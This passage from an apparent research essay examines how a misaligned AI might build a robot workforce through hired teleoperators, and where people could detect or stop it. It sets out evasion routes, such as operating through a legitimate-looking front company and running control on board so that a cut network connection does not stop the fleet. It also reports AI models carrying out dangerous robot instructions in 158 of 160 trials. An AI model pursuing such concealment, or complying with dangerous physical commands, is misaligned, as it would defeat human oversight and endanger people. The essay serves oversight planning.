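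At $190 an hour, having Astra handle three-quarters of the rescues for the 10,000-robot fleet would cost about $34 million a month, compared with $225,000 for the operators it replaced. A misaligned AI with access to its own computers wouldn't pay retail prices, but the work would still take up computers it could use for something else.

These prices may fall quickly. The same change to Astra's tools cut the cost per attempt from $164 to less than $13 without a new model. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) claims that the best policies improved more than ninefold on its index in three months, compared with 2.4-fold in the previous year. It projects that, if this pace holds, within a year the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark, at about $12 per task. Playground sells robot evaluations, and three months is a short period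 to extrapolate from. Even if the projection is right, each task would cost about as much as a Manila operator earns in a day.

Language models are likely to take over decisions before they take over difficult movements. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) found that general-purpose AI agents were good enough for tasks that mainly require planning. Berman and colleagues tested models that could accept, change or replace the movements suggested by a trained policy. On familiar tasks, every model interfered and made the policy worse, but on new tasks that the policy couldn't do alone, the strongest models helped a little. An AI that improved at this could handle most requests for advice and leave people to deal with problems such as tangled laundry and fallen bottles.

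AI can also replace some of the engineers who turn recordings into policies. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 program a robot dog. Claude finished four tasks in under ten minutes, while the faster of two human teams took three hours, but it couldn't make the dog steer a beach ball precisely. *AI coding agents taught robots how to install GPUs and cut zip-ties* describes a system in which coding agents reset the robots' tasks, check the results and improve the policies over repeated rounds. Such a system lets robots practise with less human help, so an AI might need fewer demonstrations from hired operators.

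So hired operators may matter to an AI only for a few years, and mostly for tasks that robots do with their hands. That period could be shorter if models learn to grasp as quickly as they learned to put blocks in bowls, or much longer if the remaining problem is the hardware of the robots' hands.

### Skills that the hardware can't record

If a robot's hardware lacks a sense of touch, neither an operator's recordings nor trial and error can supply it. The argument's fifth premise is therefore weakest for work that people do by feel, such as connecting cables behind a panel. Robot repair involves a lot of this work.

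Binder replies that people farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. He also expects factories to change once machines do the work, for instance by mounting a tool directly on the robot's arm instead of giving the robot a hand to hold it. Lee is generally more sceptical about robots, but he agrees that cheap, reliable ones with poor hands could do most tasks if the machines they operated had bigger knobs.

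Prostheses show that an intelligent controller can do a lot with a simple gripper. But their users feel the pull of the cable and the pressure on the arm, while an operator watching a screen often has no such feedback. Redesigning the work to suit the robot is a more convincing answer, and it succeeded in the JET reactor and on the seabed. That takes time and people, though, so an AI would still depend on people at the start. Existing equipment, including the chip factories that AI systems depend on, would need human hands for longer than new factories would.

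### Who could refuse or notice

The plan depends on many people and companies that could refuse to take part. Operators could stop working, a contractor could cancel, a bank could close the account, and a robot maker could refuse an order or cut off its cloud service. Whether they would do so depends on what they know. An operator who picks up one object after another may not know what the project is for, and the contractor may know only the name of the company that pays.

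A large workforce makes discovery more likely. The chance that an operator will work out who the customer is and report it is unknown, but if it were one in 10,000 each month, 25,000 operators would have a 92% chance of producing at least one report in the first month. With 125 operators, the chance would be about 1% a month and 14% over a year. Discovery is therefore most likely at the beginning, when the AI also depends most on people.

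If an AI controlled the robots directly, it would remove the operators, who are the people most likely to refuse a dangerous task. Robocurve tested whether AI models controlling robot arms would follow dangerous instructions, such as pouring bleach and ammonia into one cup or putting a screwdriver in a toaster. On the four tasks that didn't involve stabbing a doll, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra attempted the task in 158 of 160 trials, according to Tom's Hardware. Nobody has run the same test on hired operators. Some of them would probably follow the instructions too, but they could tell someone about it afterwards.

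Binder doubts that governments could prevent an automated economy, because the profits would be so large that some country would allow it. This is plausible for robots that make money for their owners, but less convincing for a fleet that a government knows is controlled by a misaligned AI, since it would threaten the host country too. Governments would first have to discover that the AI controlled the fleet, though, and they would have little reason to investigate one that operated like an ordinary business.

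How an AI got its workforce would affect who noticed. People it hired openly would know they were working for an AI and could ask who was responsible for it. Acting through a company would attract less attention, because the contracts and payments would look like ordinary outsourcing, but investigators could question the company's owner or directors. Seizing robots could be much faster, but their owners would soon notice. A training programme takes months of steady work, so an AI would probably get more from a company that looked legitimate than from stolen robots, and better robot security would do little to prevent that.

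### Signs to watch and places to intervene

The most direct measure of whether robots are getting closer to working without people is the human share, reported alongside the number of finished tasks and separately for new sites. The number of robots per on-site attendant matters just as much, but companies publish it even less often. If one technician could look after 200 humanoids for a year, most of the objection about repairs would no longer hold.

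Cotra wants to see graphs of how fast robot hands are improving and how many humanoids manufacturers make. She also wants somebody to map the whole chain of AI production, from mines to power stations, and track how many people it needs. Lee would watch how much the robots cost and how easy they are to repair. He thinks if companies keep buying specialised machines and hiring people to do the last 1% of each job, people will remain essential for a long time. A rapid increase in humanoid sales would make him think he was wrong.

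The price of direct AI control is another useful sign. Hired operators will have an advantage in difficult handwork as long as a model costs $190 an hour and can't load a dishwasher. If models became cheaper and could do this kind of work, an AI could skip hiring operators, and rules about operators would no longer help. If models instead stay poor at precise grasping for several more years, companies will train more operators, and an AI would find them easier to hire.

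Oversight could begin with the firms that rent out robots or supply operators. They could check which person or company is behind a large order, as banks do with new accounts, and ask what the work is for. These checks would be excessive for a $30 cleaning visit but would add very little to the cost of an order for 1,000 robots. Contractors could also tell operators who the final customer is and give them a way to report concerns to someone outside the company. Both measures would benefit operators even if no AI ever tried to build a robot workforce.

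AI developers can also look for this activity. If a model controls robots from a developer's cloud, every image and command passes through the developer's servers, where software can flag a model that is running many robots at once. Berman and colleagues argue that safety tests should give models the tools they would have in practice, because a model that can hardly move a robot arm by itself may do well with a trained policy. Developers could extend this by testing what a model can do with a budget and a team of remote operators.

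A robot fleet gets harder to stop as humans do less of the work. Cutting the network connection stops robots that rely on operators or a cloud model, but a robot that runs its control policy on board can keep working. Alt and colleagues warn that shutting down such a fleet could mean visiting many warehouses, hospitals and homes, and that a permanent connection for stopping the robots would create security and privacy problems. As a compromise, each robot could stop working unless it regularly received permission from an organisation that neither its operator nor its AI controls. An attacker could then stop the fleet by blocking the permission, a risk that would be acceptable for robots that stack shelves but not for ones that care for patients.
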